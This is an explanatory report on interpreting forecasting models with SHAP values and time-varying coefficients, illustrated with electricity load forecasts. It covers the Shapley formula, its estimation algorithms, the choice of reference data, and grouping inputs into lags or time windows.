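# Explaining forecasting models with SHAP values and plots of time-varying coefficients

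## What a forecasting model does and what can be explained about it

A forecasting model estimates a future value of a quantity from its past values and other information available at the time. Grid operators use such models to plan how much electricity power stations must supply tomorrow, and central banks use them to forecast inflation and output. Some models are a single short equation that is easy to read, but others contain thousands or millions of numbers, and even their builders need separate tools to find out how an input affects the result. This report covers two such tools. SHAP values (short for Shapley additive explanations) divide a single forecast among its inputs, while plots of time-varying coefficients show how an input's weight in an equation changes over time. The two are not interchangeable, though analysts sometimes treat them as if they were.

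### A load forecast and its inputs

Electricity load, the power that consumers draw from the grid, is a convenient example because the records are long and most people know from their own habits why it rises and falls. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly load data from January 2015 to September 2025 for TransnetBW, which runs the transmission grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Load there typically peaks at roughly 14 gigawatts.

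A lag is a past value of a series that serves as an input, such as the load 24 hours or 168 hours (one week) earlier. A covariate is any input other than past values of the series being forecast. Hertel and colleagues used three covariates: outdoor temperature, solar irradiance (sunlight matters because rooftop panels reduce what households take from the grid) and a marker that equals 1 on Sundays and public holidays and 0 on other days. The marker is known years ahead, but an operator has to use weather forecasts, which contain errors. The study instead used reconstructed past weather, a common substitute when no archive of old weather forecasts exists, so its accuracy figures are better than an operator should expect in daily use.

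The horizon is how many steps ahead a model forecasts. With a horizon of 24 hours, a forecast made at midnight covers every hour of the coming day. The horizon limits which lags the model can use. At midnight, nobody has measured the load at 5 p.m. yet, so a forecast for 6 p.m. cannot use the load one hour earlier. The modeller can either use only lags that reach back before midnight or feed in the model's own forecast for 5 p.m. in place of the measurement, in which case any error in that forecast carries into later ones.

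Modellers fit a model on data from a training period and measure its errors on data from a later test period, which they did not use for fitting. Hertel and colleagues trained their purpose-built models on January 2015 to September 2023, used the following year to choose between settings, and tested on October 2024 to September 2025. The test period comes last because a model trained on Wednesday's data and tested on Tuesday's would have information that a real forecaster would not yet have.

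Load series also show three regularities that affect any explanation of a forecast. Autocorrelation is the dependence of a series on its own earlier values. When load at 3 p.m. is unusually high for the time of day, load at 4 p.m. probably will be too. A trend is a lasting rise or fall in the level, such as the growth in demand when more households install heat pumps each year. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as the drop in load every Sunday. These regularities overlap. The weekly cycle alone makes load resemble the load 168 hours earlier, so a heavy weight on that lag may reflect only that cycle.

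### Reading a linear equation

The simplest useful model for this task multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results:

$$\hat{L}_t = a + b_1 L_{t-24} + b_2 L_{t-168} + c\,T_t + d\,H_t$$

Here $\hat{L}_t$ is the forecast load for hour $t$ in megawatts, $L_{t-24}$ and $L_{t-168}$ are the two lags, $T_t$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and $H_t$ is 1 on public holidays and 0 otherwise. The coefficients in this example are invented: $a = 900$, $b_1 = 0.6$, $b_2 = 0.3$, $c = -20$ and $d = -1{,}200$. If the load was 8,000 MW yesterday and 8,200 MW a week ago, and today is an ordinary working day with a temperature of 5 °C, the forecast is 900 + 4,800 + 2,460 − 100 = 8,060 MW.

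Each input is multiplied by a number called its coefficient, which gives the change in the forecast when that input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. If the forecast is 8,060 MW, a temperature one degree higher lowers it by 20 MW to 8,040 MW. A public holiday at the original temperature lowers it by 1,200 MW to 6,860 MW.

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its input. If temperature were measured in degrees Fahrenheit, its coefficient would be about −11, and the forecasts would be the same. The definition also holds all the other inputs fixed, so the coefficient leaves out much of what happens in a real cold spell. Suppose the temperature drops by one degree and stays there, and load behaves as the equation predicts. Load rises by 20 MW on the first day. On the second day, the input for yesterday's load is also 20 MW higher, which adds another 12 MW. After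 some weeks the total increase approaches 200 MW, ten times the 20 MW given by the coefficient.

Some coefficients mean little on their own. The university course slides *10 dynamic regression* contain a fitted equation for daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, where daily values are very roughly 200 to 350 units. The equation includes both temperature (coefficient −7.947) and its square (0.1865). Together they imply that warming from 10 to 11 °C lowers demand by about 4.0 units, while warming from 30 to 31 °C raises it by about 3.4. The turning point is near 21 °C, which is consistent with people heating in winter and using air conditioning in summer. The weekday coefficient, 31.8, can be read directly as the extra demand on a weekday compared with other days at the same temperature.

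### Forests and neural networks

A decision tree sorts observations into groups and uses the average of the training observations in each group as its forecast. A small tree might forecast 8,600 MW for working days below 10 °C, 8,100 MW for warmer working days and 7,000 MW for holidays at any temperature. Warming from 9 to 11 °C then lowers the forecast by 500 MW on a working day and has no effect on a holiday. Warming from 11 to 13 °C has no effect on either, so the tree has no single temperature coefficient. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting, the method behind the widely used program XGBoost, adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the previous trees. Although each threshold is easy to read, there are thousands of them, and no one can work out their combined effect by reading the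 trees.

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to them, and repeats these steps on the results through several layers. Its weights look like coefficients, but beyond the first layer they multiply intermediate values that already mix load, temperature and calendar. An engineer therefore could not see how a cold morning affects the forecast by reading the weights, even with a complete list of them.

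Forecasters put up with opaque models for their accuracy. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) forecasts TransnetBW's load a full week ahead, using data from 2015 to 2019. Copying the load from one week earlier gave a typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of 652 MW. Linear regression reached 554 MW and XGBoost 387 MW. A Transformer, a type of neural network designed for sequences, reached 263 MW, less than half the linear model's error. The comparison probably overstates the opaque models' advantage somewhat, because a modeller can improve a linear equation by adding squared terms, as in the Victorian example, or products of inputs, such as temperature multiplied by a marker for the evening hours, though each added term also makes the equation harder to read.

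### Two ways to get an explanation

A short linear equation needs no separate explanation because a reader can follow the calculation. The same holds for generalised additive models, which replace the straight-line effect of each input with a curve that a reader can plot. Forests and networks have to be explained after they are trained. Post-hoc attribution divides a trained model's output among its inputs without changing the model, typically by altering or withholding inputs and recording how the forecast changes. SHAP is a post-hoc attribution method, and Hertel and colleagues describe it as the most popular explanation framework in the energy sector.

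A readable equation can still be an unreliable guide to which inputs matter. Swapping the two lag coefficients in the invented example, so that yesterday's load has a weight of 0.3 and last week's 0.6, moves the forecast from 8,060 to 8,120 MW, less than one per cent. If the two lags nearly always move together, it is hard to tell from the data which version fits better, even though the main input is yesterday's load in one and last week's in the other.

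An explanation can also be local, covering one forecast, or global, covering a model's behaviour over many forecasts. A linear coefficient works as both, because it is the same at every hour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) calls it a direct and global view of an input's effect. SHAP values are local, but analysts usually turn them into a global score by averaging their absolute values over the whole dataset, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes.

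Averaging hides large effects that occur rarely. Suppose a holiday marker shifts the forecast by 1,200 MW, but only on ten days a year. Its average effect over the year is about 33 MW. An input that shifts every forecast by 100 MW has an average effect three times as large, so it ranks higher, even though the holiday marker matters far more on those ten days.

### Four questions that readers confuse

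| Question | Example | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this forecast have this value? | Why was the forecast for 7 January so low? | SHAP values for that forecast |
| Which inputs does the model rely on in general? | Over a year, does past load or temperature move the forecasts more? | SHAP values averaged over many forecasts |
| How does a relation change over time? | Does a cold day add more load in 2025 than in 2015? | The path of a time-varying coefficient |
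| What causes the outcome in the world? | How much would a heat-pump subsidy add to winter load? | Neither tool without further assumptions |

The 7 January example is real. In Baden-Württemberg, 6 January is a public holiday, and in 2025 the next day was the first working day after the long Christmas break. The forecast for that day came from Chronos-2, a neural network already trained on a large collection of other time series, and it was too low. The SHAP values in Hertel and colleagues' 2026 study show that the holiday marker raised the forecast, as it should on a return to work, while the previous day's low load lowered it. An operator can learn from this that the previous day's load is a poor guide after a long break, and that the forecast is then worth checking.

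*Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) gives a typical example of a model's overall reliance on its inputs. In a boosted-tree model of daily demand, the previous day's demand moved the forecast by 8,470 megawatt-hours on average, far more than any other input, with the day of the week second. Such a ranking describes one model of electricity demand rather than demand itself. Hertel and colleagues found that two models used the same German data differently. Chronos-2 inferred the weekly pattern mostly from past load, whereas TabPFN-TS used the holiday marker to forecast low demand on Sundays. The marker accounted for 4.5 per cent of total importance in Chronos-2 and 6.5 per cent in TabPFN-TS, although their average errors were close (156 and 163 MW).

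A sequence of SHAP values can mislead readers about whether a relation has changed. In the invented equation, the temperature coefficient is fixed at −20. Compared with a mild day of 10 °C, a day at 0 °C adds 200 MW to the forecast and a day at 20 °C subtracts 200 MW. Plotted by date, the contribution of temperature rises and falls every year, even though the relation between temperature and load stays the same. A time-varying coefficient isolates that relation. It is the weight of an input in a linear equation, allowed to differ from one date to the next, and the sequence of its estimates is the coefficient path. If heat pumps spread, the path for temperature might drift from −20 towards −35 over a decade. In a financial example from García-García and colleagues, the "value" factor (the tendency of cheaply priced shares to earn higher returns) can be a strong positive influence in a recovery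 and vanish or reverse in a liquidity crisis. A single fixed coefficient would hide this difference. However, the path describes only the equation that the analyst fitted, so it does not explain the operator's actual forecasts if those come from a neural network.

Neither SHAP values nor plots of time-varying coefficients show what causes the outcome. An input can be useful for forecasting if it moves with the outcome, even if it doesn't cause it. The textbook section *5.9 Correlation, causation and forecasting* points out that ice-cream sales can give reasonable forecasts of drownings at a beach resort, because more people buy ice cream and more people swim on hot days. SHAP values for such a model would correctly attribute part of the forecast to ice-cream sales, since the model uses them. The coefficient on ice-cream sales could also stay positive for years, even though selling less ice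 cream would not prevent any drownings.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. People who are the subject of a model's prediction want the first kind, while a biologist searching measurements of gene activity for the genes that matter wants the second. The best choice of SHAP method depends on which kind of explanation the user needs. Even an explanation that is true to the data finds associations, which may or may not be causes. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP software's documentation, supports using SHAP to see what a model is doing and to spot problems, but cautions against using it as a guide to what decision-makers should change.

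People often take that step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published applied papers, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In the invented equation, temperature contributes 100 MW more at 5 °C than it would at 10 °C, but one further degree of warmth lowers the prediction by 20 MW instead of raising it by 100 MW. That error concerns only the model's own arithmetic. To estimate a real-world effect, such as what a heat-pump subsidy would do to winter load, an analyst needs an explicit causal model. This states which quantities influence which, including anything that affects both heat-pump uptake and power demand, such as rising incomes or new housing.

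## Computing SHAP values for one forecast

A SHAP value is an input's average effect on a forecast over all the orders in which an analyst could add the inputs. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the calculation fits on a few lines.

### A load forecast with two inputs

Suppose a model forecasts a country's load, in gigawatts, from yesterday's load $L$ and a holiday marker $H$:

$$f(L,H) = 20 + 0.6L - 8H - 0.1LH$$

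The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. An extra gigawatt yesterday raises the forecast by 0.6 GW on a working day but only 0.5 GW on a holiday.

The model forecasts a load of 42 GW for today, a holiday, after a load of 60 GW yesterday. SHAP compares this with a reference forecast, which here is the model's forecast of 50 GW for a working day that follows a load of 50 GW. Removing an input here means setting it to its reference value, so the reference forecast is the forecast with every input removed. The SHAP values divide the difference of −8 GW between the two inputs, the type of day and the previous day's load.

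The analyst computes the SHAP values by running the model on every coalition. A coalition is a subset of inputs that keep today's values while the others are set to their reference values.

| Inputs that keep today's values | $L$ | $H$ | Forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Load | 60 | 0 | 56 |
| Holiday | 50 | 1 | 37 |
| Both | 60 | 1 | 42 |

If load comes first, it raises the forecast from 50 to 56 (+6), and the holiday then lowers it to 42 (−14). If the holiday comes first, it lowers the forecast from 50 to 37 (−13), and load then raises it to 42 (+5). Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of +5.5 for load and −13.5 for the holiday, which add up to the total change of −8.

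The attributions differ by 1 GW between the two orders because the interaction term contributes −0.1 × 10 × 1 = −1 GW. Each order assigns the whole term to the input added second, so the average assigns half to each input. This equal split is a convention, since nothing in the model determines how much of the −1 GW is due to the load and how much to the holiday.

### The general formula and its axioms

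For a model with $M$ inputs, let $N$ be the full set of inputs, $S$ a coalition and $v(S)$ the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values. The SHAP value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the forecast when input $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, for instance, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 when it contains only one of them.

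Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions and introduced the name SHAP. Its main attraction is that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast.
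- Symmetry: two inputs that change every coalition's forecast by the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy player: an input that never changes a coalition's forecast gets zero.
- Linearity: if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two models. The SHAP values of a random forest are therefore the averages of the values in its trees.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One is consistency, which means that an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every coalition as before.

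The guarantee holds only once $v(S)$ is defined, and the axioms don't specify what should replace a removed input. The example replaced each one with a single fixed value. Analysts more often draw replacements from background data, a set of past observations. Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the inputs kept, while conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given those inputs. When inputs are correlated, the two methods can give quite different SHAP values, even though both satisfy the axioms.

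### Linear models and autoregressions

In a linear equation the order makes no difference. Adding input $i$ to any coalition replaces its reference value $r_i$ with its actual value $x_i$, which moves the forecast by the coefficient $b_i$ times the difference, whatever the other inputs are. Every term in the average is the same, so

$$\phi_i = b_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee give this result with each input's mean as its reference value. Their printed version mistakenly uses the intercept as the reference forecast, which is right only when the inputs average zero. In general, the reference forecast is the intercept plus the sum of each coefficient times its input's reference value.

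The linear load equation from the previous section gave a forecast of 8,060 MW. The reference is a working day at 10 °C with a load of 7,900 MW both the day before and the week before, for which the equation forecasts 7,810 MW. Yesterday's load of 8,000 MW then contributes 0.6 × 100 = 60 MW, and last week's 8,200 MW contributes 0.3 × 300 = 90 MW. The temperature of 5 °C contributes −20 × −5 = 100 MW, and the holiday marker contributes nothing. These SHAP values add up to the 250 MW difference between the two forecasts. Yesterday's load has twice the coefficient of last week's but a smaller SHAP value, because it was closer to its reference.

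*Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) shows that the same formula applies to an autoregression (AR model), which is a linear equation whose inputs are all lags of the series itself. For example, if a series averages 50 and the model is $\hat{y}_t = 10 + 0.5y_{t-1} + 0.3y_{t-2}$, a last value of 60 and an earlier value of 45 give a forecast of 53.5. Measured from the average, the last value contributes +5 and the earlier one −1.5. To forecast one step further ahead, the model uses its first forecast as the latest value. Written in terms of the two observed values, the equation becomes $15 + 0.55y_{t-1} + 0.15y_{t-2}$. The contributions change to +5.5 and −0.75, so the attribution depends on the forecast horizon even when the data are the same.

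Villani and colleagues also give closed forms for moving-average (MA) models, which forecast from their own recent errors instead of recent values. These results are less reliable. To express the forecast in terms of past values, the proof replaces each past error with the change in the series from one step to the next. The two are equal only if the model had forecast no change, which is not true of MA models in general. After this substitution, the weight on the most recent value is the first error coefficient, and the weight on most other values is a difference between neighbouring coefficients. The stated formula also gives these differences the opposite signs from the derivation.

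Consider a model with one past error, a coefficient of 0.5 and a mean of zero, which shows the problem. Rewriting it exactly in terms of past values gives an infinite series of weights that starts 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, whereas the substitution gives only 0.5 and −0.5. It is safer to treat the past errors as the inputs. With a reference error of zero, each past error's SHAP value is its coefficient times the error.

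The same paper covers ARMA models, which combine lags and past errors, and VARMAX models, which extend them to several series and add covariates. For a covariate, the closed form is again the coefficient times the covariate's difference from its reference value. The printed formula uses only the diagonal entries of the coefficient matrices, but explaining how a lag of one series affects the forecast of another requires the off-diagonal entry for that pair. The terms for past errors have the same flaw as those in the MA result.

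### How the reference forecast fixes the question

A SHAP value always answers the question "compared with what?", and the reference forecast supplies the comparison. The load forecast of 42 GW can have very different explanations:

| Reference | Reference forecast | Load | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day, load of 50 GW the day before | 50 | +5.5 | −13.5 |
| Holiday, load of 50 GW the day before | 37 | +5 | 0 |
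| Working day, load of 60 GW the day before | 56 | 0 | −14 |

All three rows are correct. An operator who asks why demand will be low on a Thursday probably wants the working-day comparison. An operator who knows it is a holiday and asks why demand is high for one needs the second row, where the marker contributes nothing.

With several rows of background data, the reference forecast is the average of the model's forecasts for those rows, and each SHAP value is the average of the values computed with each row as the reference. If the background consists of the working day and the holiday in the first two rows of the table, the reference forecast is 43.5 GW, which is not the forecast for any actual day, and the SHAP values are +5.25 GW for load and −6.75 GW for the holiday marker. If the background is a whole year, ten holidays lower the average forecast of the linear equation from the previous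 section by about 33 MW, so the holiday marker contributes about +33 MW to every ordinary working day. Readers may mistake this contribution for an error because the day is not a holiday.

The choice of background data is easy to overlook because software sets it by default. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the open-source forecasting library Darts, uses hourly electricity consumption in Zurich. Darts uses the training data as background unless the user supplies other data. The tutorial's training data cover three weeks of August 2022, but it supplies the following week as background instead. Either way, the SHAP values measure the distance from a late-summer average, so with the same background, the values for a January forecast would mostly reflect the difference between winter and summer.

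### Explaining the change between two forecast runs

Sometimes the natural reference is an earlier forecast. US banks forecast their credit losses repeatedly, for the Federal Reserve's stress tests and to decide how much to set aside for bad loans. Between one run and the next, the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the model's code may all change. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, take the earlier run as the reference and treat each of these as one input. A coalition is then a run that uses some inputs from the new forecast and the rest from the old one.

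The load example can be read this way too. Suppose an operator first ran the model with yesterday's load entered as 50 GW and the holiday marker missing, then corrected both. The forecast fell from 50 to 42 GW. Correcting the load added 5.5 GW, and including the marker subtracted 13.5 GW. No one has to choose background data, because both forecasts come from real runs.

Many analysts instead replace the inputs one at a time in a fixed order, which is called walk analysis. The result depends on the order. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts a price of $2 and a volume of 16 units, or sales of $32. The actual price was $1 and the volume 10 units, so sales were $10. If the analyst corrects the price first, price accounts for $16 of the $22 gap and volume for $6. If the analyst corrects the volume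 first, price accounts for $10 and volume for $12. Averaging the two orders assigns $13 to price and $9 to volume. Because the reference here is the actual outcome, the same arithmetic explains a forecast error instead of a revision.

The number of runs is manageable when the inputs are few and large. Once both end-point runs exist, five inputs require 30 hybrid runs and ten require 1,022. Every hybrid must also run and make economic sense, which is harder to achieve. For example, a new model version may need data that the old loan file lacks, and the analyst then has to treat the model and the file as a single input. Mei and Lin provide formulas for the computation required but no results from a real bank, so it is hard to judge how often this problem arises.

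### Calculating with many inputs

The number of coalitions doubles with every added input. Each Zurich forecast in the Darts tutorial has 72 inputs, which form about 4.7 × 10²¹ coalitions, and evaluating each coalition requires one forecast for every row of background data. The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that estimate SHAP values without evaluating every coalition. Forecasters are most likely to encounter permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

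Permutation sampling uses a random selection of orders instead of all of them. For each order, the program starts from the reference, switches in the actual inputs one at a time and records the change at each step. It then averages the changes for each input. The changes in every order add up to exactly the whole gap, so the averages do too, even when the individual values are still rough. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the program has sampled enough orders. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many.

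The Python package SHAP runs through each order forwards and then backwards. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one such pair gives exact values if no interaction in the model involves more than two inputs. The load and holiday example has only two orders, so one pair covers both. A network that combines load, temperature and hour of day in one effect needs more pairs. According to the package's documentation, each pair requires $2(M+1)$ evaluations of the model on the whole background dataset. With $M = 72$ inputs and 100 background rows, explaining a single forecast takes 14,600 model forecasts for one pair, or 146,000 for the ten pairs that the package's older interface uses by default.

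KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. Each sampled coalition is one observation, with a 1 for every input that keeps its actual value and a 0 for every other input, and the outcome is the forecast for that coalition. The program fits a linear equation to these observations and forces it to match both the reference forecast and the actual forecast. A coalition of size $|S|$ gets the weight

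$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With four inputs, the weight is 0.25 for a coalition of one or three inputs and 0.125 for a coalition of two. Small and large coalitions get more weight because they isolate the effect of adding or removing a single input. The regression coefficients are exactly the SHAP values if every coalition is included, and estimates of them if only a sample is. Each coalition requires running the model once over the background data.

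Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than an older method that sampled orders separately for each input. Mayer and Wüthrich derived a formula for KernelSHAP's sampling error. In a four-input example, it agreed well with the spread over 1,000 repeated runs, even with only 256 sampled coalitions. They still prefer permutation sampling. Villani and colleagues point out that with long input windows, KernelSHAP's weights become too small for the computer to represent. The binomial coefficient in the formula for the weights exceeds the largest standard floating-point number at about 1,030 inputs, or roughly six weeks of hourly lags, unless the program works with logarithms.

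*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presented TreeSHAP as an exact method that uses the structure of decision trees to avoid running the model on each coalition separately. The most widely used version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, removes an input by following both branches wherever the tree splits on it and weighting each by the share of training observations that took it. The small tree in the previous section forecasts 8,600 MW for cold working days and 8,100 MW for warmer ones. If 40 per cent of the working days in the training data were cold, removing temperature gives 0.4 × 8,600 + 0.6 × 8,100 = 8,300 MW. The time needed to explain each forecast is proportional to the number of trees, times the leaves per tree, times the square of the depth, and does not depend directly on the number of inputs.

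Path-dependent TreeSHAP is fast, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) notes that it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical forecasts. Another version of TreeSHAP uses explicit background data and takes longer. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) presents a faster algorithm for this version and reports that the SHAP package's running time grows with the number of forecasts multiplied by the number of background rows, whereas that of newer algorithms grows with their sum. The package also caps the background at 100 rows for this version, according to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), so the reference forecast may be based on a small sample of the data.

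| Method | Models | Main cost per explained forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Linear | One multiplication per input | Exact |
| All coalitions | Any | $2^M$ × background rows | Exact |
| Permutation sampling | Any | $2(M+1)$ × background rows, per pair of orders | Estimate, exact if interactions involve at most two inputs |
| KernelSHAP | Any | Sampled coalitions × background rows | Estimate |
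| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees | Trees × leaves × depth² | Exact for its way of removing inputs |

Current software usually picks the method for the user. Darts applies the linear formula to linear regressions and permutation sampling to neural networks. Its developers rejected two faster methods, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP, because they work only with certain network designs and do not supply the reference forecast that the usual plots need (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026, *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*). The R function *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight inputs. With more inputs, it samples orders of the inputs until the values are precise enough, and it reports standard errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still calls KernelSHAP the default for arbitrary models, but neither tool defaults to it.

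For boosted trees, XGBoost has its own implementation of path-dependent TreeSHAP, which the SHAP package also calls. Wettenstein and colleagues wrote a replacement that ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast on CPUs and whose running time hardly depends on tree depth. XGBoost's developers merged it for the release after version 3.2.0. Pretrained forecasting networks such as Chronos-2 are less well supported. Of the ten open-source libraries that Dai and colleagues compared in June 2026, seven offered such networks, but only Darts and nixtla could also explain the networks' forecasts.

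### Standard plots and what they hide

A waterfall plot explains a single forecast. It starts at the reference forecast and adds one bar per input, upwards or downwards, until it reaches the actual forecast. A force plot lays the same bars end to end in a single row. In the holiday example, the waterfall plot would run from 50 up to 55.5 and down to 42. The model never forecast 55.5, and the plot doesn't show that each bar includes half of an interaction. When there are many inputs, the plot shows the largest bars and merges the rest. Neighbouring lags can also offset each other. In the Darts tutorial's forecast for 1 a.m. on 31 August, consumption at midnight a day earlier contributed +3,936 and consumption at 1 a.m. contributed −9,165. The plot would show two tall bars in opposite directions, although their combined contribution was about −5,229.

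A summary plot, or beeswarm, covers many forecasts. Each input has a row with one dot per forecast, placed horizontally by its SHAP value and coloured by the value of the input. In the tutorial's plot for the 12-hour horizon, the dots for high recent consumption lie to the right, so high values raised the forecast. The plot doesn't show dates, so large contributions from a single cold week look the same as equally many spread over a year. It also doesn't show which dots in different rows belong to the same forecast. The bar version shows only each input's average absolute SHAP value, so it omits the direction of the effect as well.

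A dependence plot shows the SHAP values of one input against the values of that input. For a linear model with a fixed reference, the points form a straight line that crosses zero at the reference value and has the coefficient as its slope. In the tutorial, consumption exactly 24 hours before the forecast hour gives such a line. When inputs interact, the slope no longer equals the model's response. In the load and holiday example, with the working day as the reference, the SHAP value of load is $0.6(L-50)$ on working days and $0.55(L-50)$ on holidays. The model's response on a holiday is 0.5 GW per gigawatt of load, so the slopes show only half of the difference between the two kinds of day. In a larger model, vertical scatter at the same input value is a sign of interactions, but the analyst has to colour the points by another input to see whether it is involved.

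SHAP values plotted against the date restore the time order and are the closest of these plots to a coefficient path. As the temperature example in the previous section showed, the line can rise and fall every year while the model's equation stays fixed. It can also jump when the reference forecast changes. If an analyst retrains the model every month and uses the latest training data as background, the reference forecast changes each month, and so do the SHAP values, even for identical inputs. Darts also labels dates in two different ways. When it explains many forecasts at once, it labels each row with the start of the forecast, so the row for midnight at the 12-hour horizon describes the forecast for 11 a.m. When it explains a single run, it uses the forecast hour itself. An analyst who overlays the two without shifting one of them could match a morning peak in demand with the contributions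 to a forecast for late evening.

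## Choosing whether to explain variables, lags, time windows or horizons

Before computing SHAP values for a forecasting model, the analyst has to decide what counts as one input. One test case in *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) is a model that forecasts temperature at Jena in Germany from the past 24 hours of 14 weather variables. If each variable at each hour counts as one input, there are 24 × 14 = 336 inputs and 2³³⁶ coalitions, a number with 102 digits. If each variable's whole history counts as one input, there are 14 inputs and only 16,384 coalitions, but a single score for air pressure doesn't show whether the model responded to the pressure an hour ago or yesterday. Scoring all 336 inputs separately keeps the timing, but it requires many more model runs and produces a table too long for most people to read.

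Time steps, windows, groups of variables and summary features such as last week's average fall between these extremes. From here on, a "unit" is whatever the analyst keeps or removes as a whole.

### Grouping before or after the calculation

An analyst can add up the SHAP values of a variable's cells to get a score for the variable, but this sum can differ from the value the variable gets when treated as one unit. Suppose a model adds 12 MW to a forecast only when three cells all keep their actual values: the load at 5 p.m., the load at 6 p.m. and the temperature at 6 p.m. As separate units, the cells get 4 MW each, so load gets 8 MW in total. If the two load cells form one unit, load and temperature get 6 MW each. The two calculations agree when no interaction involves more than two cells, so they always agree for linear models.

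*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) argues for grouping readings before computing SHAP values. A group can be all measurements at one instant, one variable over the whole input window, or several related variables over the whole window. The paper tests the method on a neural network that detects cyberattacks on a small water-treatment plant from ten seconds of readings. The network caught 21 attacks. When each of the 44 sensors and actuators was its own group, the top-scoring device was the one under attack in 14 cases. Computing SHAP values for single readings and then adding them up by device identified the attacked device in only 6. When the groups were the plant's six treatment stages, the corresponding counts were 19 and 8.

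Some of this gap could be sampling error rather than an effect of grouping. The calculation for single readings sampled 3,428 coalitions to estimate 690 values, about five per value, whereas ShaTS used up to 880 for each of its 44 values. The test is also valid only if the network relied on the device under attack. In an attack on one valve, ShaTS put most of the weight on a different valve in the same treatment stage, and the network may well have used that one. Grouping by device more clearly saves time, because there are 44 values to compute however long the input window is. The running time hardly changed between windows of 2 and 60 seconds.

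### Time steps, with the distant past pooled

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains predictions based on much longer histories. Its model scores bank transactions for signs of account takeover, and a client's record can contain more than 2,000 logins, payments and changes of settings. TimeSHAP can treat each variable, each event or each cell (one variable at one event) as a unit, and removes a unit by replacing its values with training averages. Event contributions show when something important happened but not which variable mattered. In one case of fraud, the latest payment contributed 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48.

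To keep the number of events manageable, the program pools the old ones. It first splits the sequence just before the latest event and computes exact SHAP values for the two parts, which takes four coalitions. It then moves the split back one event at a time until the value of the older part falls below a tolerance, and treats all events before that split as one unit. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median number of units fell from 138.5 to 14, and exact calculation became possible for 58 per cent of sequences, up from 10 per cent. The results also varied less between repeated runs, though the standard deviation was still about as large as the average value.

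In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object that pooling assumes the earliest steps matter least. Load forecasting is a counterexample, since the load 168 hours ago is often among the most useful inputs. TimeSHAP would keep that lag separate, because the older part's contribution would stay above the tolerance until the split reached it. But it would also keep all the unimportant hours in between as separate units, so it would save little time. A worse failure can occur when old contributions offset each other. If one event adds 0.3 to the score and an earlier one subtracts 0.3, their total is near zero, so TimeSHAP can pool both and hide their effects.

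### Windows and groups of variables

WindowSHAP groups neighbouring time steps of a variable into windows anywhere in its history. The simplest version cuts the history into windows of equal length. A sliding version compares one window with everything outside it, moves the window along and averages the scores where windows overlap. The dynamic version starts with the whole history as one window and repeatedly halves any window whose SHAP value exceeds a threshold, until none does or the number of windows reaches a limit. For a hospital model with 62 variables over 120 hours, grouping ten hours at a time cut the computing time by 80 per cent compared with KernelSHAP.

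Windows suit questions about broad periods. García-García and colleagues point out that an analyst explaining a predicted government default can use them to distinguish a year of gradual deterioration from a shock in the last week. However, a window's score doesn't show when within the window the effect arose. Nayebi and colleagues divide each window's value equally among its time steps, so the scores still add up, but the equal shares don't show how the time steps' contributions differed. In the Darts forecast from the previous section, the midnight value raised the forecast and the 1 a.m. value lowered it, but an equal division would give each hour about −2,615.

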